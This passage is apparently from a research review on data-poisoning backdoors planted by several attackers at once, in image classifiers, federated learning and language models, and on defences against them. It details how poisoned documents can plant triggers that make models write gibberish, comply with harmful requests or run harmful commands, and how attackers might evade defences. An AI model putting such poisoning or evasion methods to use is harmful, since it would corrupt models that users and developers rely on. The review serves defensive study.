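Without rehearsal, one backdoor survived and two were lost, as with independent attackers. Liu and colleagues describe the survivor as the most recent backdoor, although in their numbering it belongs to the second of the three clients. On CIFAR-10, one of the lost backdoors recovered from 3.6% to 38.9% after another 30 rounds.

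They attribute the losses to updates that point in conflicting directions. In an early test, the last-layer cosine similarity between pairs of updates was between −0.17 and −0.04. Exactly opposite updates would score −1, so the conflict was weak. The clients also attacked in different rounds, so the server would not have averaged these updates together. It is more likely that each client's local training undid the previous backdoor, and that rehearsal worked because the client kept seeing examples of that backdoor.

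Liu and colleagues also designed special triggers that alter different colours and image frequencies, but these seem to matter less than the rehearsal. White triangles in different positions did about as well on CIFAR-10 and better on CIFAR-100, where they averaged 99.5% against 87.8% for the special triggers.

Selfish attackers would find rehearsal hard to copy. Each would have to reveal its trigger and label to the others and use nearly half its poison to maintain their backdoors. Each would also be tempted to free-ride on the others' rehearsal.

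### More attackers or a split trigger?

In 2020, Xie and colleagues introduced the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which several clients work towards the same label. Each client trains on one piece of a shared trigger, and the finished model responds to the whole trigger. Xie and colleagues reported that four clients with a piece each beat one client with the whole trigger, and many later papers built on the idea that splitting a trigger makes it stronger.

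Lian and colleagues point out that this comparison changes two things, because the split attack also has four times as many attackers. They reviewed 19 studies of such attacks and found none that compared a split trigger with a whole one used by the same clients. To make comparisons fair, they define an attacker's budget as five quantities:

- the number of malicious clients
- U, the number of malicious updates they submit
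- P, the number of poisoned examples behind those updates
- Ω, the total weight of those updates in the server's averages
- Q, the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned examples

Two attacks are update-matched if they have the same U, P and Ω, and pixel-matched if they have the same U and Q. Splitting a trigger over the same examples can't satisfy both definitions, because each example then has only part of the trigger.

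Lian and colleagues compared one client using the whole trigger, four clients using the whole trigger, and four clients using one piece each. The trigger was four short horizontal bars near the top-left corner. The attackers joined at random during a 200-round window, and only honest clients trained for the next 100 rounds. The versions within each comparison had the same clients, data and order of selection. The experiments took 875 training runs, with five repeats of most settings.

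The table gives the ASR of the whole trigger at the end of the attack, then 100 rounds later. The MLP and the CNN are both small networks, but only the CNN is designed for images.

| Dataset and network | One client, whole trigger | Four clients, whole trigger | Four clients, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 86.7%, 81.6% | 99.3%, 97.5% | 100.0%, 100.0% |
| MNIST, CNN | 41.5%, 18.4% | 92.0%, 67.3% | 36.0%, 29.0% |
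| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 63.9%, 62.3% | 97.8%, 96.1% | 99.4%, 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | 29.9%, 19.0% | 94.4%, 79.3% | 40.6%, 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5%, 17.2% | 87.0%, 53.2% | 86.4%, 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3%, 23.7% | 81.1%, 60.8% | 75.4%, 44.3% |

#### Adding clients

Adding clients with the same trigger and label helped in every repeat. Across 30 comparisons, including other settings and games with 14 attackers, the average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. An effect this large and consistent is unlikely to be luck, even with only five repeats.

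The number of separate attackers mattered less than the total number of malicious updates they sent. Lian and colleagues recreated a version of DBA in which four clients each send one enlarged update, and they also tested a single client sending four. After 100 honest rounds, four clients that each used the whole trigger were 6.1 points ahead of a single client that attacked four times and 22.8 points ahead of one that attacked once.

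In another run, Lian and colleagues tested a fixed pool of poison in the federated setting. Four clients each used the whole trigger on a quarter as many images as a lone attacker would, so the total amount of poison was about the same. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the four clients had an attack success rate of about 81%, compared with 51.5% for the lone attacker. The server gave every update equal weight, regardless of how many poisoned images the client had used, so spreading the same poison over more updates made the attack stronger.

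#### Splitting the trigger

Splitting the trigger had a smaller effect, ranging from a loss of 16.5 points to a gain of 18.5 when both attacks were tuned equally. The table shows much larger losses on the two CNNs because Lian and colleagues had chosen the number of training passes to suit clients with the whole trigger. When they allowed up to six passes instead of two, the split attack matched or beat the whole-trigger attack on average.

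Whether splitting helped depended mostly on where the pieces were. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, after 100 honest rounds, splitting lost 9.6 points when the bars were close together, but gained 3.8 points when they were eight pixels apart and 16.6 when they were in the four corners. Moving the pieces also changed their distance from the edge of the image, so separation may not be the only cause. Lian and colleagues added these tests after seeing their main results and treat them as exploratory.

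Splitting the trigger also taught the model several small triggers, each of which partly worked alone. In models trained on separate pieces, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% when clients trained on the whole trigger. In 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces, one piece alone succeeded at least 80% of the time, and none required all four pieces for the attack to work.

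This makes the four clients with one piece each a rough model of independent attackers who use different triggers but happen to target the same label. Their triggers clearly coexisted, unlike those in Datta and colleagues' 2021 games. But Lian and colleagues did not test a lone client with a single piece, so we can't tell whether the clients helped one another or just didn't interfere with one another.

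### When does another attacker help?

The averaging rule gives a rough way to compare these cases. Let Lᵢ be the global model's error on attacker i's triggered images, judged by the label the attacker wants. Let gᵢ be the gradient of that error, which points in the direction that increases it fastest, and let uⱼ be client j's update. If the updates are small, then after one round

change in Lᵢ ≈ (η / n) × (gᵢ · u₁ + … + gᵢ · uₙ).

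A negative term helps attacker i. The attacker's own update should give a negative term, as should an update from someone with the same trigger and label. If a rival wants a different label and its images have similar features, its update makes the model give attacker i's images the rival's label, so the term is positive. If the model separates the two attackers' images, the term is close to zero. Honest updates tend to give slightly positive terms, which is why backdoors fade. The approximation fails when an attacker multiplies its update by 100.

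Li, Gu and colleagues give a similar explanation without the formula. If triggered images from different attackers share a region outside the clean classes, attackers who want the same label strengthen the same link between that region and the label, while an attacker who wants a different label replaces that link.

Random selection makes both effects stronger. When the server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, a lone attacker joins 10% of rounds, while at least one of four attackers joins 35%. If the four share a trigger and label, one of them renews the backdoor about every three rounds instead of every ten, so it has less time to fade. If they want different labels, each attacker still waits ten rounds on average between turns, and the server receives about three rival updates in that time.

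Lian and colleagues note that studies of attackers with several targets rarely test the same attackers with one shared target. Their four-client experiment could make this comparison if each client kept its piece of the trigger and only the labels changed.

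## Do several backdoors coexist in large language models?

Several backdoors can work in the same language model, at least when their triggers are distinct. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, planted three at once, and each worked about as well as it did alone. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors that made a model do different and sometimes opposite things. In both studies a single team chose all the triggers, so neither directly tests backdoors from rival attackers.

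The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs seems to depend little on how much other text the model trains on. If so, many attackers could succeed at once without each needing more poisoned documents, although nobody has tested this. When attackers poison different stages of training, the one who poisons the later stage has the advantage.

### How language-model backdoors differ

A backdoor in an image classifier can only change which label the model picks from a fixed list. Attackers have many more options with a language model because it writes text. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists triggers based on particular words, writing style or sentence structure. The planted behaviour might be answering harmful requests, slanting the sentiment of a reply or writing insecure code. In an example from *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), putting "Please carefully"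 before a request to summarise a review makes the model judge the review's sentiment instead.

Unlike attackers who want different labels for the same image, two attackers who want different things from a language model can sometimes both succeed. For instance, a single reply can be both in German and in capital letters.

Attackers can also poison the training data at different stages. The model first learns from a huge body of mostly public text (pretraining). Developers then train it on example requests with good answers (instruction tuning), and often on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference training). Someone who edits web pages can poison the pretraining text, and a contractor who writes example answers can poison the instruction data.

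### Three triggers in the same instruction data

Sivapiromrat and colleagues fine-tuned three small models (Llama 3.2-3B, Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 2.5-3B) on ten tasks with about 500 examples each. The triggers were the names "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France". They inserted each name into 150 examples, spread over three sentiment tasks and two toxicity tasks, and changed the answers to the one they wanted. Each trigger therefore poisoned 3% of the training examples.

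They trained each model on one trigger at a time and then on all three together, keeping 150 examples per trigger. Most of the image experiments lacked this fixed-budget comparison. The table gives the ASR on tasks not in the training data.

| Trigger | Llama, alone and together | Gemma, alone and together | Qwen, alone and together |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 89.5%, 88.2% | 98.6%, 98.8% | 89.1%, 89.1% |
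| Martin King | 90.1%, 90.2% | 95.9%, 96.5% | 90.9%, 92.3% |
| Paris France | 91.7%, 91.5% | 94.4%, 94.9% | 91.2%, 90.7% |
| Tom Jerry (never planted) | 19.9%, 21.0% | 20.1%, 21.7% | 18.8%, 18.4% |

No trigger's ASR changed by more than 1.5 points, and the average change was close to zero. Chance could easily account for differences this small. Another table in the same paper gives 86.8% for "James Bond" alone in Llama, 2.7 points below the figure here.

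When the input contained "Tom Jerry", a name that hadn't been planted as a trigger, the models still gave the attacker's answer about 20% of the time because they made mistakes. This baseline rate stayed the same with three backdoors, so the extra poison didn't make the models noticeably worse at the tasks.

All three triggers had the same target and were easy to tell apart. These were favourable conditions, like those in which ten image triggers with a shared target averaged 98.5%. The experiment is good evidence that independent attackers who want the same thing needn't interfere with each other. It doesn't show what would happen if one attacker wanted "positive" and another "negative".

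### Similar triggers with the same goal

Sivapiromrat and colleagues also tested altered versions of the "James Bond" trigger. In a model trained on that trigger alone, reversing the two words greatly reduced the trigger's success rate. Replacing "James" with "Jim" lowered the rate, but not to zero.

They then trained Llama on "James Bond" together with other two-word triggers, all used for the same goal. Some triggers had very similar embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model), and others had less similar ones.

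| Test phrase | "James Bond" only | With very similar triggers | With less similar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| James | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| Bond | 40.8% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| One token between the two words | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Twenty tokens between the two words | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

Similar triggers made the backdoor respond to a much wider range of phrases. Extra poison alone can't explain this, because the less similar triggers had almost no such effect. But both groups strengthened the complete "James Bond" trigger by about the same amount, so there is no good evidence that similarity made the original trigger stronger.

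Independent attackers with the same goal could accidentally help one another in this way. If their goals were opposed, the same similarity would probably hurt them, as it did when two groups in the résumé experiments used characters that the tokenizer merged. Karan and colleagues later added a third group that wanted the same job label as one of the original two. It raised that group's success and lowered the other's.

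### Repairing the model

Sivapiromrat and colleagues compared the poisoned Llama's weights with those of a clean version to find where the poison had changed the model most. The largest differences were in the embeddings and in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. The researchers reset some of these parts to their values from before fine-tuning and retrained them on the same dataset without the poison.

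Retraining only the MLP layers reduced the average attack success rate from 90.3% to 26.8%. Retraining the embeddings as well lowered it to 23.0%, almost the same as the 22.6% from retraining the whole model. These two repairs save only a modest amount of retraining, because they still cover 66% and 78% of the weights. They also require a clean copy of the training data, and a developer who has one could fine-tune the original model again.

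### Do the backdoors occupy separate parts of the model?

Sivapiromrat and colleagues infer from the stable success rates that the triggers occupy "distinct and non-conflicting regions" of the model's latent space (its internal representations). But the success rates measure only the model's outputs, and three triggers with the same goal could produce the same results by activating one shared mechanism.

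Bouger and colleagues provide a better test, because their eight backdoors had different goals. One trigger switched the model's output to French and another to German. The other six made the output positive, negative, upper case or lower case, or made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

Bouger and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama and Qwen models for 50 steps, with each of eight backdoors in 1% of the samples, or about 500 samples per backdoor. The larger Llama model, with eight billion weights, learned all eight. The smaller Llama model and both Qwen models learned one or both of the case-changing backdoors only weakly. The researchers didn't plant any of the backdoors alone, so we can't tell whether the other backdoors caused this.

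They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after its trigger. In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either case-changing backdoor also disabled the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Training for the same time on clean text had no such effect, so ordinary forgetting wasn't the cause.

This suggests that some backdoors shared part of their mechanism even though each trigger produced its own behaviour. Bouger and colleagues also measured how much each removal changed the model's internal activity. The more closely the changes from removing one backdoor matched those needed to disable another, the more likely the removal was to disable the other backdoor too.

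However, the removal training may have taught the model to ignore strange three-word phrases in general. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. When they replaced one trigger with a row of owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one.

A backdoor can also share components with a model's normal abilities. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied triggers that switch the language a model writes in. They identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most important for the trigger and the ten most important for choosing a language normally. The overlap they report works out to three to six shared heads, depending on the model.

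When two attackers' backdoors rely on the same mechanisms in a model, a developer who finds and removes one may also disable the other without knowing that it exists. The success rates don't measure this risk to attackers.

### How many documents does an attacker need?

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether larger pretraining datasets protect against poisoning. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

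The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers spread 100, 250 or 500 of these documents randomly through the training data.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern, as increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on a backdoor that made the model give harmful answers.

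A theoretical result helps explain why adding clean text need not weaken a backdoor. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, proved a lower bound on success for competing groups, much like Battiloro and colleagues'. For a classifier that fits its data perfectly, a simple version in terms of document counts is

success ≥ 1 − (H + R) / n,

where n is the number of the attacker's own documents, H is the number of honest documents that contain the trigger, and R is the number of rivals' documents that contain it. This version assumes the worst case, in which all of those other documents strongly support a different output.

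The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset. If nobody else uses the trigger, H and R are both zero, and adding more honest text doesn't affect the guarantee. But if the trigger is an ordinary phrase such as "James Bond", H grows with the dataset, so more honest text weakens the guarantee. When H and R are zero, the bound guarantees success from a single document because it assumes that the model learns every example perfectly, so it can't explain why the gibberish attack needed more than 100.

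### Would many attackers dilute one another?

If 1,000 attackers each added 250 documents to the largest model's training data, their poison would total about 420 million tokens, or 0.16% of the text, at the average document length in the gibberish experiment. All 1,000 backdoors should work if the triggers are distinct and success depends only on the number of poisoned documents each attacker adds.

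This is an inference, because the experiments varied the amount of clean text, not the number of attackers, and other attackers' poison isn't the same as clean text. A thousand strange phrases followed by a thousand kinds of strange output might teach the model to produce strange output after any strange phrase. That would help attackers who all wanted gibberish, but not attackers with different goals.

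There is some evidence against such confusion. In the language-switching and fine-tuning experiments, the models mostly behaved normally when given phrases that resembled the trigger. But each of those models contained only one backdoor. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes interactions between several attackers' triggers in one model as unexplored.

A minimum number of documents would also make it very important whether attackers share a fixed pool or each have a fixed budget. Four attackers dividing 1,000 documents would have 250 each and succeed, but ten would have 100 each and fail. The success rate would fall sharply as attackers joined, much as in the backfiring effect, even if their backdoors did not interfere with each other.

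### Why 250 is not a universal number

The gibberish backdoor is simple, and other behaviours may need more or less poison. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that ten examples can be enough to make an instruction-tuned model mention a chosen name or place, but that longer outputs are harder to poison.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues (2026) found a much less successful backdoor. An attacker planted 2,500 documents in the pretraining data to make the finished agent run a harmful command when it encountered a rare string of characters. The agent ran the command for only 1.4% of prompts, even though one success in 32 attempts was enough for a prompt to count. Each document was about 200 tokens long, so together they contained only slightly more text than the 250 gibberish documents. This backdoor also had to survive instruction and preference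 training, whereas the gibberish backdoor was tested straight after pretraining.

With 200 times as much poison, the rare string worked on 20% of prompts in the same series of runs. A different trigger, any file path containing the word "anthropic", reached 92.7% with that amount, and it also worked on paths that were not in the poison. Broad triggers seem more likely to cause conflicts between attackers, because two people could easily choose the same company name but would almost never choose the same random string.

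Studies also disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable once developers have finished training them. Hu and colleagues found that the file-path attack's success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for poison that had no trigger and made models favour one of two named things. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The two studies planted such different behaviours that model size may not explain the disagreement.

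### Attackers at successive stages

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who poison different stages after pretraining. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. To poison the instruction-tuning data, they added a trigger phrase to some harmful requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. To poison the preference data, they added the trigger to some requests and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

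Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, about 90, gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% immediately after instruction tuning. Clean preference training then brought the ASR close to zero. The next table shows the results when one attacker used the same trigger at both stages in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. The preference training used DPO, which directly makes preferred answers more likely.

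| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned preference pairs | ASR after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed poisoning budget of 1.5% across both training stages works better than putting it all in one. But the percentages refer to two different datasets, so the budget wasn't a fixed number of examples. Their results do show that poisoned instruction-tuning data can matter even when it appears to have no effect alone. They call this the "single-attacker illusion".

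The effect was stronger with PPO, which trains a reward model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Poisoning only instruction tuning or only the reward model had little effect, but poisoning both worked in every model tested except the smallest.

Those results come from one attacker with one trigger. Sanderson and colleagues also tested two independent attackers with different triggers on Llama-3 8B. One poisoned 1% of the refusal examples and the other 1% of the preference pairs. They measured the harm with an unpoisoned reward model, which gives lower scores to more harmful answers. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the earlier attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the later attacker's. With both triggers, the score was about the same as with only the later one.

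The later attacker clearly had the advantage, but this doesn't show that their poison damaged the earlier backdoor, because clean preference training would probably have disabled most of it anyway. The later attacker might even have helped the earlier backdoor a little, since both attackers wanted harmful answers. To separate these effects, someone would have to train two models on the same earlier poison, then train one on clean preference data and the other on the rival's poison.

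Backdoors from an earlier training stage can survive later stages. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after instruction tuning and 91.3% after clean preference training. The preference data taught models to avoid harmful answers. This directly opposes the behaviour Sanderson and colleagues planted but has less to do with running a command when a file path appears, which may be why their backdoor disappeared and Hu and colleagues' survived.

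An early backdoor can also survive later poisoning by other attackers. Bouger and colleagues used Gaperon models, whose developers had deliberately planted French and German triggers during pretraining. After the team added six more backdoors, the original two still worked. In the image experiment with ten successive attackers, by contrast, each new backdoor usually erased the previous one. But the Gaperon models received all six new backdoors together in only 50 training steps, so there was much less time for the original two to be erased.

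An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes one that, after clean fine-tuning, succeeds two to four times as often as earlier methods. It hasn't been tested against a rival who poisons the later data.

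## Can a defender stop many backdoors at once?

Most backdoor defences are designed for one attack and work much less well against several. Alex and colleagues tried six established defences on networks with six or seven backdoors, and none stopped every attack. Their own defence, BaDLoss, lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on GTSRB, but it discards 40% of the training data. Other researchers have used records of who contributed which data, but this fails when attackers collude. Defenders have achieved the lowest attack success rates by planting their own backdoors in language models, though so far only against one attacker at a time.

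### Why defences built for one attack fail

Neural Cleanse is a widely used defence. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the network put any image into that class. Getting the network to label any picture "truck" normally takes a large change, but if "truck" is an attacker's target label, a patch of a few pixels is enough. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose change is far smaller than the median across classes.

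Suppose an ordinary class requires a change of 80 pixels and an attacked class requires only 5. If attackers target one class out of ten, the median is 80 and the attacked class stands out. If they target seven, the median is 5 and no class is far below it.

Alex and colleagues' explanation for the failure of Neural Cleanse fits their CIFAR-10 network, where attackers targeted seven of the ten classes. It doesn't fit GTSRB, where they targeted only six of 43, so the median should have come from an untouched class. Neural Cleanse still changed nothing there, although it had stopped four of the same six attacks when each was used alone. The sizes of the changes it found for each class would help explain this, but Alex and colleagues don't report them.

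The table gives the average ASR after each defence.

| Defence | What it discards before retraining | CIFAR-10, one attack | CIFAR-10, seven attacks | GTSRB, one attack | GTSRB, six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | Images that activate neurons linked to a suspected trigger | 55.6% | 81.1% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| Activation Clustering | The smaller group, if a class splits into two inside the network | 66.3% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 88.8% |
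| Spectral Signatures | The 15% of images with the most unusual internal representations | 21.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 80.8% |
| Frequency Analysis | Images whose frequency spectrum resembles that of known triggers | 9.9% | 28.5% | 61.2% | 73.9% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | The 15% of images that the network learns fastest | 81.3% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 86.2% |
| Cognitive Distillation | The 15% of images that the network recognises from the smallest area | 50.5% | 67.2% | 69.7% | 81.7% |

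Frequency Analysis has the lowest figure for seven attacks, but it discarded so much of CIFAR-10 that the retrained network's clean accuracy was 9.8%, no better than guessing. Part of the rise on GTSRB comes from the single-pixel trigger, which worked only when other attacks were present. Extra attackers don't make every defence worse, since Anti-Backdoor Learning did better on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks than against one.

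Spectral Signatures was the best usable defence on CIFAR-10, but three of the seven backdoors still worked more than 91% of the time. With this defence, one of those three, the pattern blend, had an attack success rate of 1.9% when it was the only attack and 99.8% when the other six were present. The defence discards 15% of the images and only about 8% were poisoned, so it could have removed all the poison if it had ranked the images correctly. It also examines each class separately, and every attacker had a different target label, so it never had to handle false labels from two attackers in the same class. Either the other attacks changed how the network represented the pattern blend, or the result was an accident of one training run.

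These tests may be somewhat unfair to the older defences. Alex and colleagues mostly used default settings, which the inventors had chosen with a single attack in mind. In the last stage of Anti-Backdoor Learning and Cognitive Distillation, the network unlearns the suspicious images, but Alex and colleagues instead removed those images and retrained the network.

### Repairing a network after training

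A defender who receives a finished network can't filter the training data but can try to repair the network. Li and colleagues tried this on networks with ten backdoors, using 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the average ASR after each repair, and the clean accuracy for the networks whose attackers shared a target.

| Repair | Shared target | Random targets | Next class | Clean accuracy, shared target |
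|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 88.3% | 82.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 79.9% | 86.3% | 70.3% | 91.4% |
| Fine-pruning, which also removes neurons that clean images rarely activate | 65.1% | 80.1% | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Neural Attention Distillation, which trains the network to imitate a fine-tuned copy | 30.8% | 62.9% | 53.5% | 85.5% |
| Anti-Backdoor Model, which exploits interactions between triggers | 23.7% | 68.1% | 49.3% | 89.5% |
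| Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which removes neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights | 9.7% | 79.1% | 67.5% | 85.3% |

The repairs left an average attack success rate between 10% and 80% when the triggers shared a target, and between 49% and 86% when the targets varied. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the number of triggers, which makes the backdoors harder to forget and the neurons' responses less consistent. But every case used ten triggers, so their number can't explain why backdoors with a shared target were easier to remove. Triggers that share a target may activate some of the same parts of the network, as the cross-activation results suggest, in which case removing those parts would disable several backdoors together.

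Averages hide large differences between attackers, and a defence can help some while hurting others. When the targets were random, Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced WaNet's ASR from 100% to 3.0% but left Dynamic's at 100%. It also raised the Adv trigger's ASR from 39.4% to 83.6% and BadNets' from 55.7% to 65.5%. Those two triggers had probably been competing because the network confused them, and the pruning may have helped it distinguish them.

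Li and colleagues did not try to repair networks containing a single backdoor, so their results don't show how much of the difficulty came from having ten. Their tests of detectors show the effect of several targets more clearly. Neural Cleanse and three newer methods recognised poisoned networks well when all ten attackers shared a target, because one class then stood out. When the targets varied, the detectors' scores fell by 40% to 50%, and none could identify the target classes.

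Combining methods may work better. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues first used unlearning to expose the backdoors and then fine-tuned the network, pruned it or applied Anti-Backdoor Learning. They report an ASR of 3% or less and clean accuracy above 90%, but give no breakdown by trigger or target. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) describes these three combinations as resource-intensive and says they often fail against triggers with little poisoned data. It proposes a repair without retraining, in which the defender compares a layer's responses to clean and compromised inputs and filters out the directions in which they differ most.

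### How BaDLoss works

Earlier defences relied on opposite assumptions about how quickly a network learns poison. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for images that the network learns unusually fast, because a trigger is a simple clue. Other methods rely on the network learning poison slowly, because the false label contradicts the picture. Alex and colleagues found both patterns among their seven attacks. The network learned the random blend more slowly than clean images when the share of poison was low, and faster when it was high.

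BaDLoss therefore looks for images that the network learns at an unusual pace in either direction:

1. The defender adds 250 images to the training set that somebody has checked by hand.
2. The defender trains a network for 30 passes and records its loss, or error, on every image after each pass. Passes in which the average loss suddenly more than doubles don't count.
3. For each unchecked image, the defender finds the 50 checked images with the most similar loss records and calculates the average distance to them.
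4. The defender discards the 40% of images with the largest distances and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

If sᵢ is the list of losses for image i, and g₁ to g₅₀ are the lists for its 50 nearest checked images, the distance is

distance of image i = (‖sᵢ − g₁‖ + … + ‖sᵢ − g₅₀‖) / 50,

where ‖sᵢ − g₁‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists, treated as points in space. The defender needs no guess about what the triggers look like, how many there are or which labels they target.

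On CIFAR-10, BaDLoss brought six of the seven backdoors below 8%, but the sinusoid fell only from 45.4% to 33.5%. Its poisoned images have correct labels, so their loss records may look ordinary, although BaDLoss reduced the same attack to 1.8% on GTSRB. The most successful remaining attack on GTSRB was the frequency attack, at 49.3%. Alex and colleagues tuned the defence on CIFAR-10 and applied it to GTSRB without adjustment, so the GTSRB result is a fairer test.

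Clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.1% to 94.8% on GTSRB. These losses are modest considering how much clean data the defender discards. BaDLoss discarded 40% of the CIFAR-10 images. Only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, so at least four-fifths of the discarded images were clean, and they made up over a third of all the clean images.

On GTSRB, BaDLoss did better against six attacks at once than against single attacks, with an average attack success rate of 10.3% compared with 32.7%. The pattern blend attack, for example, still worked 34.0% of the time when it was the only attack, but only 0.2% of the time alongside the other five. The other attackers' poison might make the blended images easier to distinguish from clean ones. Each setting was run only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

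Alex and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the defence could try to evade it by choosing a trigger and a poison share that make the network learn the poison at a normal pace, or by optimising the poisoned images directly to have ordinary losses. A selfish attacker would find this difficult to get right, because other attackers' poison also changes the network's training.

BaDLoss may also discard too many images from rare classes, because the network learns those classes less steadily. Alex and colleagues expect it to do much worse in self-supervised contrastive learning, where a network learns by comparing images without labels, because poisoned and clean images then have similar loss records.

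The fixed 40% limit on discarding would be a problem in a dataset with very many attackers. The settings of the 2022 Oxford game with 100 attackers imply that 44% of the pool was poisoned. Even a perfect ranking would leave about one in fifteen of the remaining images poisoned. A defender could discard more, but would first have to know that so much of the pool was poisoned.

### Fake attackers and missing contributors

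A defender who collects data from known contributors has information that BaDLoss doesn't use. In 2021, Datta and colleagues proposed two defences for this situation, agent augmentation and agent indexing.

In agent augmentation, the defender invents some attackers, divides 60% of its own images among them, and gives each a different trigger made of random pixels. It adds the triggers to the images without changing their labels. Datta and colleagues describe this as using the backfiring effect for defence. But unlike the real attackers' poison, the defender's images have correct labels, so a simpler explanation is that the network learns to ignore the noise by seeing many correctly labelled noisy images.

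In agent indexing, the defender trains one model for each contributor, using everyone's data except that contributor's. When a contributor later submits an image, the defender classifies it with the model trained without that contributor's data. If an attacker submits an image containing a trigger, the model classifying it was therefore not trained on that trigger.

The table gives the average ASR and then the clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. For comparison, Datta and colleagues tested CutMix, a standard technique that pastes parts of one training image into another.

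| Attackers | No defence | CutMix | Agent augmentation | Agent indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5%, 92.6% | 45.8%, 84.5% | 7.4%, 78.9% | 4.5%, 87.6% |
| 2 | 45.4%, 89.4% | 30.6%, 85.2% | 7.7%, 77.4% | 7.4%, 86.5% |
| 5 | 22.3%, 88.6% | 17.8%, 82.0% | 6.5%, 78.5% | 3.7%, 89.4% |
| 10 | 12.7%, 79.2% | 14.3%, 78.9% | 5.2%, 76.2% | 2.1%, 85.3% |
| 100 | 9.3%, 74.5% | 7.8%, 72.7% | 3.1%, 71.0% | 2.2%, 82.1% |

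On MNIST, agent augmentation and agent indexing both kept the average attack success rate below 2.5% in every game. With a single attacker, agent augmentation reduced clean accuracy by 13.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 on MNIST, while agent indexing reduced it by 5.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.0 on MNIST.

When there is only one attacker, agent indexing leaves only the defender's clean data, so it also serves as a test without poison. The ASR was then 4.5% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on MNIST. It should have been about 10% if the test images had included the target class in the usual proportion, so Datta and colleagues probably left that class out. Compared with these no-poison rates, agent augmentation came within a few points of removing the backdoors on CIFAR-10 and removed them completely on MNIST.

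The clean accuracies are harder to believe. A ResNet-18 trained only on the defender's clean digits scored 90.1%, although the much simpler network that Gu and colleagues used for the original BadNets attack scored 99.5%. With 100 attackers, leaving one out removes only 0.6% of the pool and shouldn't change accuracy much, but clean accuracy rose from 74.5% to 82.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.1% to 88.5% on MNIST. The comparison between the two defences may still be right, but the size of the accuracy loss is uncertain.

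#### When attackers collude

Datta and colleagues acknowledge that agent indexing fails if two attackers share a trigger and target label. Excluding one attacker's data then leaves the other's poison in the model, so the trigger still works. One person with two accounts could cause the same failure, so the defence depends on new accounts being hard to open.

It could also fail by accident. If attackers with random-pixel triggers and a shared label create a single backdoor triggered by noise, as they may have done in the 2022 Oxford games, leaving out one attacker would achieve little, because the others' data would maintain the backdoor. This weakness didn't show in the 2021 games because attackers with a shared label did badly even without a defence.

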